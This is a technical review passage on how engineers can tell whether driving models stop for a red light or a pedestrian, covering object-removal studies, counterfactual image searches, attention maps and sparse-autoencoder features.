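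A good model would produce small effects like these at an overdetermined stop, but so would a model that gives little weight to traffic lights. A third possibility is that Alpamayo relied more on the car's recorded motion because the researchers gave it only one still image from the front camera.

### Rankings that change with the seed

In this study, an engineer who took the object with the largest effect as the main cause of a stop would often get a different answer with a different random seed. Only about 40 percent of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there across the three runs, and two thirds of all objects moved by more than two places in the ranking.

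Some of the rankings were also odd. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect. Elsewhere, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, and a traffic light facing away from the camera ranked above the car directly ahead.

Panda and colleagues attribute part of this to the redundant cues discussed earlier. The same cues are present in every run, so redundancy alone doesn't explain why the order changes, but it can make all the effects so small that noise determines their order. The rankings are therefore likely to be least reliable at junctions like this one, where the stop has more than one sufficient cause.

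The removals also had no consistent effect on accuracy. In 49.3 percent of cases, the best of the model's sampled trajectories moved closer to what the human driver had done, which is about what chance would produce. Among the objects whose removal had the largest effects, the size of the effect was almost unrelated to whether accuracy improved (rank correlation 0.03).

### Six models with a pedestrian in the way

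Yang and colleagues examined what a shift in a model's plan achieves. They tested three end-to-end models (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three VLAs (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5) on 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. They used the pedestrian removals and darkened images described earlier.

Testing six models on 246 scenes gave 1,476 cases. At the recorded speed, 35 of them met the half-metre criteria for avoidance and showed a larger effect than the change of lighting did. The car was standing still in most of the recordings, and the right plan was usually to stay there, so this low number isn't strong evidence against the models by itself.

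The replays at 4 and 8 m/s are more informative. The model needed to react to the pedestrian in 787 cases but showed avoidance in only 15 (1.9 percent). In the typical case, having the pedestrian in view changed the clearance by no more than 0.03 metres and the planned distance by no more than 0.08 metres.

The half-metre requirement is not strict. If a car travelling at 4 m/s brakes gently, at 2 m/s², its plan differs from a constant-speed plan by an average of about 2 metres over the 2.5 seconds the study covers, so a model that had begun to brake normally would have passed easily.

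The invented speeds are a better reason for caution, because they can contradict the images or leave too little room to brake. At the recorded speeds, 1 of the 53 cases that needed a reaction showed avoidance. This is the same rate, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

A second set of frames, from Boston and Singapore, shows how the six models differ:

| Model | Planned distance, relative to the human driver | Effect of removing the pedestrian, relative to darkening | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
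|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

A plan counts as a collision if it runs into the place where the pedestrian actually went, whether or not the pedestrian was in the model's input image. Every model's collision rates with and without the pedestrian are within 4 percentage points of each other, so seeing the pedestrian made little difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend mainly on how far a model plans to drive. DiffusionDrive, for example, plans to drive half as far as a human does and seldom reaches the pedestrian.

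They also combined several measures of safety into a score from −1 to 1 and calculated how much it improved when the pedestrian was visible, using only cases that needed a reaction. The improvement was between 0.00 and 0.10, compared with 0.57 when they replaced the model's plan with the human driver's recorded path. This comparison is rough because the human path also differs from the model's for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, but the gap is large.

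Darkening the picture changed every model's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. In the dark, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37 percent faster, SimLingo 16 percent and LTF 12 percent, and all three passed closer to the pedestrian as a result. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six models that also uses laser measurements, slowed by 8 percent. The average speeds of AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 barely changed, so the changes in their plans must have largely cancelled out. Darkness is never a reason to drive faster past a pedestrian, though the size of these changes may depend on how dark the researchers made the picture.

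### What carried over from Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues tested whether their findings from Boston, where traffic keeps right, also hold in Singapore, where it keeps left. They wrote down seven predictions based on 88 Boston frames before calculating any results for 148 Singapore frames. The test covers five models and excludes Alpamayo 1.5, which came out after they had registered the predictions.

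Four predictions held. Darkening again affected every model more than the pedestrian did. The models' ranking by planned distance stayed almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). Their ranking by steadiness around people who required no reaction was also similar, though the correlation of 0.60 only just met the threshold the researchers had set. SimLingo again had the most collisions, with about as many when the pedestrian was visible as when the pedestrian was removed.

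The exact values did not carry over well from Boston. The researchers had predicted that more than 70 percent would fall within the range estimated there, but only 60 percent did. They also predicted that the safety benefit of seeing a pedestrian would stay below 0.15, even at the upper end of its margin of error. The measured values were again low, at 0.12 or less, but the upper end exceeded 0.15 for two models. The remaining failed prediction concerned a measure the researchers have since dropped.

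An engineer could therefore reasonably apply a ranking of models from one city to another, but not a figure such as "removing the pedestrian adds 6 metres to the plan". The number of frames needed also varies widely. Fourteen were enough to show that darkening has a larger effect than the pedestrian, but showing that a model responds to pedestrians in its path would take between 57 and 1,326 frames for most models, because few frames contain someone who requires a reaction.

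### A plan that moves may not be avoiding anyone

Panda and colleagues found that removing a person moves Alpamayo's plan about as much as removing a traffic light, while in the other study, models almost never avoided a pedestrian. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Panda and colleagues measured only how far the plan moved, not whether it moved towards or away from the pedestrian.

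SimLingo is the clearest example of a model whose plan often moves a lot, but in the wrong direction. Across the 246 Singapore scenes, its plan moved substantially in more cases than the other five models' plans combined, and it moved towards the pedestrian in 32 of them and away in 13. Ranked by displacement, it would be the most responsive of the six, but it also most often planned to come dangerously close to a pedestrian within 1.5 seconds. SimLingo was trained in simulation, so the unfamiliar look of real images may explain much of this. DiffusionDrive's plan moved in only a few scenes, but usually in the right direction, with a median gain of 2.16 metres of clearance.

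The two studies also cover different lengths of time. If the difference between two plans grows with the square of time, as the averages for Alpamayo 1 suggest, the first study's average response to a person would shrink from 0.458 metres over 6.4 seconds to about 0.07 metres over 2.5 seconds, far below the second study's half-metre threshold. The models and scenes also differed. Panda and colleagues used an earlier version of Alpamayo and removed everyone the detector found, including people on the pavement.

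The direction of the change matters just as much for a traffic light. If removing a red light makes the plan shorter, the model is unlikely to be following the rule that red means stop. Neither study reports signed changes for traffic lights, and Yang and colleagues did not edit any.

### Results from recolouring the signal

Gagvani and colleagues changed the colour of signals and published examples of the plans before and after. In one scene, turning the green lights red changed the plan from driving ahead to a full stop. Turning a red light green lengthened the plan, and adding a pedestrian or a stop sign shortened it or added braking. The plans all changed in the direction one would hope for. The car's recorded motion was the same before and after each edit, so the image must have caused the difference.

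However, the researchers chose these scenes as examples of successful edits. They don't report the average change in trajectory for each type of edit, or the share of scenes in which the car went from stop to go. The examples show that a signal's colour can determine what this model does, but not how often that happens.

The size of a response is harder to interpret because the model proposes 50 trajectories, scores each, and selects the best. If a plan to stay still and a plan to drive on have nearly equal scores, a slight change in the image can switch the model from one to the other. So a complete reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends strongly on the light.

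In another published scene, which was not edited, the model was in a turning lane at a red light and chose to accelerate into the junction. After the researchers added a small network that corrected the scores of its proposed plans, it chose to stay put. The correction doesn't alter the 50 proposals, so the original model had already proposed staying put but scored a different plan higher.

*SparseWAM* measured only how far edits to the scene shifted the output of the model's image encoder, before any planning. Adding a pedestrian or removing the vehicle ahead shifted it 1.41 times as much as changing the scene to night or rain, while the ratio was below 0.5 for three general-purpose encoders. This is a good start, but the planner may still make little use of the information about pedestrians and vehicles. The study contains no edits to traffic signals.

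### The scene nobody has tested

No published study appears to have both recoloured the signal and removed the pedestrian in the same scene, so there are no results for the full two-by-two test on any current model. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the relevant road users at once but left the signals unchanged. Gagvani and colleagues have the tools for both edits and already have 95 images in which a red light has been changed to green. If any of those images also shows someone on the crossing, removing that person would produce the missing scene, which has a green light and no pedestrian.

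In the replays by Yang and colleagues, a model's plan was nearly the same with and without a pedestrian in its way. If this also holds for a car starting from rest at a green light, the last two columns of the two-by-two table will usually match, meaning the car either goes in both scenes or stays in both. That would mostly rule out the second and third rows, in which the pedestrian alone is enough to stop the car. A competent driver would produce the third row.

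Removing a red light has only a small effect on Alpamayo, which narrows the possibilities further. If the car also stays stopped when the light is turned green, the result matches the last row, where something else is keeping it stopped, such as a second signal, the vehicle ahead or its own zero speed. This prediction could easily be wrong because it combines results from two versions of the model, two kinds of edit and two sets of scenes. Running the model on all four versions of a single junction would test the prediction for that junction.

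## Can a program find the decisive change by itself?

The two-by-two test covers only the causes the engineer thought to edit, so if the car stops in all four scenes, the real cause is still unknown. A program can instead search for the smallest change to the image that turns "stop" into "go". Researchers call the resulting image a counterfactual explanation, because whatever differs from the original is a candidate cause.

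A search is guided by the tested model's output, so it can find a change that no driver would consider. Gagvani and colleagues automated the choice of edits without this kind of search. The vision-language model they used to propose edits had no information about how the driving model responds, so its proposals reflect what usually matters to drivers.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose a model M outputs "stop" for an image of the junction. A second network, the generator G, produces an image from a list of numbers z, called a latent code. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), and Zemni, Chen and colleagues, in *OCTET* (2023), both look for the code that minimises

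L_decision(M(G(z)), go) + λ · L_dist(z, z₀)

where z₀ is the code that best reproduces the original image.

- The decision term is large while M outputs "stop" and falls as "go" becomes more probable. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability of "go".
- The distance term measures how far the code has moved from z₀, which keeps the rest of the street as it was. When Jacob and colleagues left this term out in a test on portraits, the share of edited faces that still passed as the same person fell from 96 to 37 percent for a classifier of age.
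- The weight λ determines how much extra distance is acceptable for a given gain in the decision term.

The program changes only z, not the networks. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each number in z would affect the total, then moves z a little in the direction that lowers the total. STEEX takes 100 such steps. The calculation requires access to the model's internals.

Minimising this total doesn't always give the smallest change that flips the decision. In the following invented example, the model outputs "go" when p is above 50 percent:

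| Version | p | Distance | Total for λ = 0.3 | Total for λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 0 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Pedestrian faded | 10% | 1 | 2.60 | 2.90 |
| Light turned green | 60% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.71 |
| Both changes | 95% | 3 | 0.95 | 1.85 |

Turning the light green is enough to flip the decision. But with λ = 0.3, the version with both changes has the lowest total, because the decision term keeps falling after the flip. An engineer who saw that image might conclude that the pedestrian mattered as much as the light. With λ = 0.6, the search returns the version where only the light changes.

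Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *FiRe* by weakening the edits as p approaches a set threshold and stopping when p reaches it. They tested the method on faces and chest X-rays, but the stopping rule would work just as well for the junction.

### How this differs from an adversarial perturbation

If the program adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator, it would usually find an adversarial perturbation, a pattern that is too faint for people to see but that flips the model's output. Zemni and colleagues call such changes "minimal but not meaningful".

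An adversarial perturbation shows that a particular pattern can make the model output "go" with a red light and a pedestrian in full view. This matters for security. But the pattern was not in the original image, and its absence is a poor explanation of why the car stopped.

A generator trained on street scenes produces images that look like street scenes, so the program has to make a visible change, such as turning the lamp green or emptying the crossing. According to Zeng and colleagues, an earlier method called ACE combines the two approaches by starting from an adversarial perturbation and using an image generator to turn it into a more recognisable change. But even a realistic change can exploit a quirk of the model, so a visible difference is not necessarily a sensible reason to stop.

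### Repainting the street

STEEX divides an image into a map and a set of appearance codes. The map assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or traffic light, and each class has its own code. The search changes only the codes, so it can turn a light green or switch off brake lights but can't take the pedestrian off the crossing.

Jacob and colleagues applied this search to a classifier trained to output whether a car can move forward. In one scene, the search turned the light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. To test whether both changes were necessary, the researchers ran the search again and let only the traffic-light code change. The green light alone flipped the output to "move forward", even though a stopped car still blocked the way.

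The second search is close to a hand-chosen edit, and it gave the clearer answer. The first search probably changed more than it needed to, partly because STEEX squares the changes when it measures distance. Moving two codes by 1 each gives a distance of 2, while moving one code by 2 gives a distance of 4, so spreading a change over several kinds of object keeps the distance smaller. OCTET adds up absolute values instead, which removes that advantage and tends to leave more of the scene untouched.

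When the researchers let the search change only the buildings, red or green glints on their façades were enough to flip the output. An engineer listing possible causes of a stop would be unlikely to include the buildings.

### Moving and removing objects

OCTET represents a scene as 40 blobs. Each has five numbers for its position, size, proportions and rotation, and a code for its appearance. Reducing a blob's size to zero removes the object, so the method could in principle remove the pedestrian from the crossing. But the generator learned to divide scenes into blobs without labels, so a small lamp or a distant person may not have its own blob.

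The user can restrict the search to chosen blobs. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the classifier did not output "stop". Zemni and colleagues found that it would have output "stop" if that car had been closer and its brake lights more distinct. They also activated unused blobs and found that another vehicle with its brake lights on would have had the same effect. They had not expected this and suggested investigating the classifier further.

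They also tested whether such images help people understand a model. They trained a classifier to output whether a car can turn right, and deliberately made it flawed so that cars on the left could also affect its output. Two groups of 20 people saw a series of images with the classifier's outputs, and one group also saw OCTET's counterfactual for each image. Everyone then predicted the outputs for new images without counterfactuals and described what they had understood about the model.

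| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Mentioned the flaw | 65% | 0% |

The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). Guessing would be right about half the time, so people without counterfactuals had learned almost nothing. The result for the flaw is even more striking, although the researchers scored it only by checking whether an answer contained the word "left".

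The comparison group saw no explanations, so the study doesn't show that a search is more useful than a few well-chosen edits. Seven of the 20 people who saw the counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

### A pedestrian, a vehicle and a green light

*SAFE* (Samadi, Shirian and colleagues, 2023) describes an example that closely resembles the junction. The researchers trained a generator to turn images that a classifier labels "stop" into images it labels "go", and the reverse. The generator also receives a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the classifier's output, and its training penalises changes to other pixels. The classifier gave the edited images the intended label in 93.8 percent of cases, compared with about 55 percent for two similar generators without saliency maps.

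In the example, the classifier outputs "stop" for the original image. In the edited image, a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle have faded, a street sign has become a green traffic light, and the classifier outputs "go". Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned to focus on relevant features.

The image supports a weaker conclusion, that the three changes together are enough to flip the output. The green light might have flipped it alone, with the faded pedestrian contributing nothing, or only the pedestrian might have mattered. The published pair of images covers only two of the eight possible combinations of these changes.

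Restricting where the generator may edit doesn't solve this, because the pedestrian, the vehicle and the sign can all lie in salient areas. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) argues that researchers have to limit confounding factors as far as possible before drawing conclusions about a model's reasoning. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) complain that scattered edits make it hard to tell which part of an image explains the decision. Their method recalculates the editable area at every step, keeping only the most influential pixels. This makes the edits more compact, but two such edits in one image still need separate tests.

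### Undoing the changes one by one

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) offers a remedy as an optional last step. It explains the decisions of a planner built on a language model, which reads a written description of motorway traffic and outputs a lane decision and a trajectory. *DRIV-EX* adjusts the numerical representations of the words in the description until the decision changes. Converting them directly back into words tends to produce nonsense, so a second language model, trained on such descriptions, rewrites the text while staying close to both the adjusted version and the original.

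The optional step then restores the original wording in every combination of the changed passages and reruns the planner on each. With an average of 2.8 changed passages, there are about seven combinations, which the planner can process in one batch. A brute-force search of the whole description would need about 270 billion combinations, even with only three possible values per word.

For a planner based on the language model Qwen2.5, undoing changes raised the share of successful explanations from 34.4 to 55.6 percent. A successful explanation must flip the decision, keep the description valid and stay close to the original. The share of flipped decisions also rose, from 58.9 to 71.1 percent, so some of the original changes had prevented the decision from flipping.

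The same step would resolve SAFE's example. An engineer could paste the original pedestrian, vehicle and sign back into the edited image in the six untested combinations and run the classifier on each. If there were only a light and a pedestrian to restore, this would be the two-by-two test.

### One scene, several answers

Even a perfect search would not distinguish all the possibilities at the junction. This is the smallest change it would find for each row of the earlier table:

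| What the stop depended on | Smallest change that produces "go" |
|---|---|
| The light alone | Light turned green |
| The pedestrian alone | Pedestrian removed |
| Either, each enough by itself | Both changes |
| Both together | Whichever change is smaller for the generator |
| Something else | A change to something else |

In the third row, the search finds a pair of causes that single edits would miss. But if the search returns only the change to a green light, the result is as ambiguous as that of a single edit, because it fits both the first and fourth rows.

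*Looking in the mirror* (2025) assumes that one image has several counterfactuals. For a street scene, Jacob and colleagues list some, including different road markings, better or worse visibility, and new objects. They add that if users were given a complete list, they would still have to pick out the relevant ones.

The generator partly determines which counterfactual the search finds first. Distance in its latent code may not match what people consider a small change, and with another generator, removing the pedestrian could take a shorter distance than changing the light. A generator can also reproduce associations from its training images. SAFE's generator learned from whole scenes labelled "stop" or "go", so it may well have learned to clear the road whenever it adds a green light, whether or not the classifier needs both changes to switch its decision.

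The generator also has to reproduce the original image before the search begins, and small errors can remain even in areas the search isn't allowed to change. Zemni and colleagues therefore adjust the reproduction until it produces internal features in the classifier similar to those the original produces. An engineer should at least check that the model still outputs "stop" for the reproduced image, because a different output means the reproduction has already changed something that affects the decision.

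### Most searches explain classifiers

STEEX, OCTET, SAFE and MaskDiME all explain classifiers that label a single street image with a possible action but don't plan a trajectory. In the data behind OCTET, "stop" and "move forward" aren't opposites, because each label records whether the action is possible. The gleaming façades are therefore evidence about one classifier, but weak evidence about whether a driving model would respond to them.

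In principle, the decision term can be adapted to a driving model. Zemni and colleagues replaced it to explain a network that marks the drivable parts of a road. For a model that plans to cover D metres in five seconds, the term could be max(0, 2 − D), which is zero once the plan reaches 2 metres and so would remove the incentive to keep changing the scene after the decision flips. The target should exceed 2 metres by at least the noise floor, or the search may end on a plan that a new random seed would reverse. Generating consistent edits for every camera and every recent frame is harder than adapting the term.

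DRIV-EX explains a planner, but its test data contain no traffic lights or pedestrians. It also can't insert or delete words, so in a description of the junction, it could replace "red" with "green" or move the pedestrian further away, but it couldn't remove the pedestrian.

*CounterScene* (2026) looks for the one road user whose changed behaviour would make a safe scene dangerous. At the junction, this might well be the pedestrian. But that result would be about the scene's safety, and the car's model could still have stopped for the light.

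### Finding suspects nobody thought of

A search is most useful before the two-by-two test, when it can add possible causes to the list. Cardiel and colleagues checked this with planners they had deliberately flawed. One had learned to associate trucks with right lane changes and cars with left ones. The search changed the vehicle type in 89.5 percent of cases and other parts of the description in 8.0 percent. Another planner's flaw was tied to the last digit of other vehicles' speeds, which few people would think to test. The search changed those digits in 52.9 percent of cases and other parts of the description in 5.3 percent.

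They then searched a planner with no planted flaw. Of 33 cases where a small change turned "keep lane" into a right lane change that caused a collision, more than half involved a change to the car's sideways speed. A car drifting to the right is often changing lanes, so the cue is reasonable, but here it outweighed the danger of a collision.

Finding a cue doesn't show how much it matters. When the researchers retrained the planner without sideways speed and acceleration, collisions fell only from 753 to 736 in about 24,000 scenes. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced collisions to 631 but nearly doubled the error in the planned position along the road.

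An engineer could run the search on the junction scene several times, with different seeds and values of λ, and note everything that changes. If the search repeatedly turns off the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, they become a third candidate to test, alongside the light and the pedestrian. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a cause, because the generator may be unable to make the change needed. And a search confined to the image can't reveal that the car's own zero speed is keeping it stopped, since speed is a separate input.

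## Can the reason be read from attention maps or internal features?

The tests so far change the input and compare the resulting plans. Engineers can also examine the numbers a driving model computes between the camera images and the planned trajectory. Papers often show these numbers as a heat map over the image, with bright patches on the areas the method ranks as important. Even when the brightest patch covers a red light, the map alone does not establish that the car stopped for the light.

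### What a bright patch means

A saliency map estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, usually by working backwards through the network to find the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. A bright patch on the traffic light shows that the output is sensitive to those pixels, but not that red shortens the plan and green lengthens it. The plan might depend on the lamp's brightness, or on the housing, because traffic lights mark junctions and cars slow down there. Even a derivative calculated separately for each colour covers only a slight change of shade, while we are asking about a change from red to green.

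Saliency maps can also fail at an overdetermined stop. Let L be 1 for a red light and 0 for a green one, let H be 1 if the pedestrian is present and 0 if not, and allow values in between. A competent model that plans 20 metres only when the light is green and the crossing is empty could follow

D = 20 · (1 − L) · (1 − H)

The derivative with respect to L is −20 · (1 − H), which is zero when the pedestrian is there. Likewise, the derivative with respect to H is zero when the light is red. Both the light and the pedestrian would therefore be dark on the map. A dangerous model that stops only when both are present could follow D = 20 · (1 − L · H). With both present, its two derivatives are −20, so both would be bright. The dangerous model therefore has the more reassuring map in this example, though real networks are less tidy.

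*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes further problems in GTRS, a planner that scores a set of possible trajectories. Heat maps are poorly suited to showing features such as hue or lighting, and the design of the image network can produce high values in the centre of the picture that hide the meaningful ones. GTRS also gives its highest score for obeying traffic lights when the scene has no traffic light, so a map of the evidence for that score may have nothing to highlight.

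### Attention weights

Many current models divide each image into patches and represent each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. In an attention layer, a token takes in information from the others as a weighted average:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The attention weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Each weight aᵢ determines how much of token i's content, vᵢ, enters the average. An attention map shows the weights but not the content.

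In an invented example, a traffic signal has an attention weight of 0.3 whether it is red or green, and its content is −10 units of speed when red and +10 when green. Multiplied by the weight, the content lowers the planned speed by 3 units or raises it by 3, so the plans differ while the attention maps are identical. A parked car with a weight of 0.5 and a content of zero would be the brightest object on the map but wouldn't change the planned speed.

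Jinkyu Kim and John Canny published an early study of attention maps in a driving network in 2017. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez note that these maps often highlighted regions with no objects in them. Kim and Canny therefore used an intervention to decide which regions mattered, masking the highlighted ones and keeping only those that affected the steering.

Researchers still present attention as evidence that a model responds to the right things. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) adds up the attention inside boxes drawn around traffic-critical objects and divides by the boxes' area. The paper's new planner scores higher than a baseline with more dispersed attention, but a planner that confused red with green could get the same score.

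### Attention compared with removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with the effect of removing objects in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted each object in turn from the input of their planner, PlanT 2.0, and counted the object as relevant if the plan changed by more than the noise floor.

PlanT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, so there are 64 weights between any object and any part of the output. The researchers combined them in three ways:

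- *Last* uses only the final layer and averages its heads.
- *Sum* adds the weights from every head and layer.
- *Rollout* multiplies the layers' attention matrices together, with an adjustment for information that skips the attention step. It favours objects that have high attention in many layers.

They ranked the objects by the combined score and found the first score more than β times the next one. They counted that object and all those ranked above it as relevant according to attention. With scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, for example, a β of 1.1 selects only the first object, because 0.30 is 1.2 times 0.25. A β of 2.0 selects the first two.

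Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. *Last* did worst on both at every β. *Sum* had the better recall and *Rollout* the better precision. These are the results for *Sum*, with recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0:

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected | Precision, two objects selected |
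|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, single lane | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Intersection, single lane | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Each measure is shown at the β that suits it best, so no single setting achieves all of these figures.

On a straight single-lane road, the only relevant object is usually the vehicle ahead, and attention nearly always selects it. But attention also tends to select that vehicle when removing it would change nothing, so precision is only 27.9 percent. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this comes from training, because the expert that PlanT imitates adjusts its speed to the object directly ahead.

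At intersections, about half of the selected objects are relevant. The researchers attribute the improvement to intersections having more objects that affect the plan. However, recall is lower. In one scene, attention concentrated on a vehicle ahead that was leaving the intersection, and the method missed another vehicle crossing the car's path.

Recall was just under 50 percent with two relevant objects, which seems the most damaging result for a junction with two reasons to stop. The selection rule may explain this more than attention does. At a β of 1.1, the rule selects only one object whenever the top score is more than 10 percent above the next, and finding one of two relevant objects gives a recall of exactly 50 percent.

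The comparison also has the weakness of single edits. When either of two objects would be enough to stop the car, the study counts both as irrelevant and treats attention to them as a mistake. Some of the low precision may come from such scenes. Even so, a method that is wrong about half the time at intersections is a poor basis for explaining a particular stop. The study doesn't report separate results for traffic lights.

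Earlier research on the original PlanT was more favourable to attention. It judged attention by how well a rule-based driver avoided collisions when the driver considered only the object with the most attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez argue that this doesn't measure the object's effect on PlanT's own output. A pedestrian can be the most important object for safety, and receive the most attention, without being the reason for PlanT's plan.

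### Increasing the attention

Attention can still influence the plan. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) increased Alpamayo-R1's attention to chosen road users by adding a constant to their attention scores before the model converted the scores into weights. In 50 lane-change scenes, a larger constant moved the planned trajectory further. Applying the change to the first eight layers moved the plan by 2.0 centimetres, compared with 67.6 centimetres for all 36 layers.

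The plan tended to move towards the road user that received the extra attention. If the same holds for a person on a crossing, more attention to the pedestrian would not make the car more cautious. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the added constant controls where the model's attention goes but doesn't specify a particular behaviour. An engineer who finds high attention on the pedestrian therefore can't infer that the pedestrian is keeping the car stopped.

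### Breaking the internal state into features

Instead of attention weights, an engineer can examine a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state at a given layer. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so its value alone means little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It re-expresses the list of activations x as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at once:

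x ≈ Dz

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active, and most of its entries are zero. Each column of D is the pattern of activations that belongs to one feature. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce x as closely as possible, then name each feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. A feature may not match any concept people have a word for.

Gagvani and colleagues applied this to their single-camera driving model. The model combines the image, the car's recent motion and the intended route into one list of 384 activations, which it uses to produce trajectories. Their autoencoder also has 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time. Many features tended to be active in the same scenes, and the researchers found four such groups, which roughly matched slow or stopped straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns.

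A feature that is active whenever the car is stopped may only be recording the car's own speed. To measure how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with every combination of three routes and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and motion history accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining 67 percent came from the route and motion history, regardless of the image. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, which included left and right turns, but with so much of the variation unrelated to the image, it is risky to assume that a "stop" feature is responding to something in view.

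### Responding to an edit and changing the plan

The image edits described earlier are a better test because they leave the route and motion history unchanged. Gagvani and colleagues turned a green light red, added a stop sign or a pedestrian, and measured how each feature changed. Some features responded consistently, so the model's internal state contains information about these changes.

The researchers then steered single features. They raised one feature, converted the features back into activations, let the model finish its calculation, and measured the change in planned braking. If a feature rises when the light turns red, and the model uses it to stop for red lights, raising it artificially should increase braking.

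A feature's response to an edit was only weakly related to the effect of steering that feature on braking. Among the features that responded most to each edit, the two had the same sign in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the effect (0.172² ≈ 0.03). The researchers acknowledge that some visually responsive features "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

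Differences between the two measurements may explain part of this. An edit changes many features together, while steering changes one. The researchers also steered each feature in the scenes where it was already most active, which may not resemble the edited scenes, and faulty edits add noise. But an engineer usually knows only that a feature rises when the light turns red, and can hardly predict from that whether the feature makes the car brake.

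The strongest braking feature shows that a label can mislead. Raising it increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. But it belongs to the group of features most active in fast straight driving, so although it may well help explain why a moving car slows down, it probably has little to do with a car already stopped at a light.

### A feature for the light or a feature for stopping

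Running the autoencoder on all four scenes of the two-by-two test would help to distinguish a response to the light from a general response to any reason for stopping:

| Type of feature | Red, pedestrian | Red, no pedestrian | Green, pedestrian | Green, no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | high | high | low | low |
| Pedestrian | high | low | high | low |
| General stop | high | high | high | low |

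Steering could then confirm the labels. Lowering a red-light feature should make the car go when the light is red and the crossing is empty, but have no effect when the light is green and the pedestrian is there. Lowering a general stop feature should make the car go in both cases. In the original scene, lowering the red-light feature should not change a good model's plan, because the pedestrian is still a reason to stop.

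Gagvani and colleagues already have most of what they need to compare the features that respond to a red light with those that respond to an added pedestrian. A large overlap would suggest a general stop feature, but their paper doesn't report the overlap. In two published examples, a red light and an added stop sign shifted the features differently, though the scenes were also different.

The answer may depend on the layer. A model that stops for either a red light or a pedestrian has to combine the two reasons somewhere before it produces a single plan. Gagvani and colleagues concentrated on the last layer before the trajectories, where a general stop feature is most likely. They also trained autoencoders on the three earlier layers, which would be a better place to look for separate features.

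GTRS makes some of this separation explicit by giving each possible trajectory separate scores for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, making progress and so on. When a car is waiting at the junction, an engineer could check which scores are low for a trajectory that drives on. A low traffic-light score would suggest that the car stopped for the light, and a low collision-avoidance score would suggest that it stopped for the pedestrian.

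However, a score can reflect things other than what it is named for. Motzkus and Bernhard replaced individual autoencoder features with their average over the dataset and measured how much each score changed. Replacing features that respond to a vehicle ahead changed all the scores, including the traffic-light score. The researchers attribute this to a learned correlation, since the car is often approaching a light when a vehicle is close in front. A low traffic-light score could therefore partly reflect the vehicle ahead.

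The autoencoder also changes the model slightly, because it doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly. Inserting it lowered GTRS's driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. When Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features they suspected were harmful, the score rose to 0.593, though the car made less progress. Before using features to explain a stop, an engineer should check that the model still plans to stop with the autoencoder in place.

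### Information that the plan may not use

A model's activations can contain the colour of the light without the plan depending on it. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that both predict how a scene will develop and plan the car's motion. They tried to read the colour of traffic lights, and whether other cars were moving, from activations reconstructed by several kinds of autoencoder. Accuracy averaged over the two tasks was between 68 and 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They note that their overall index, which includes these tasks, doesn't measure causal relevance.

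The researchers also changed features in two simulated scenes where one of the models caused a collision, and the altered plan avoided the collision in both. These are real interventions, but the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Changes this large can alter the plan even if the model makes little use of the feature in normal driving. The researchers also found these changes by searching on the same two scenes.

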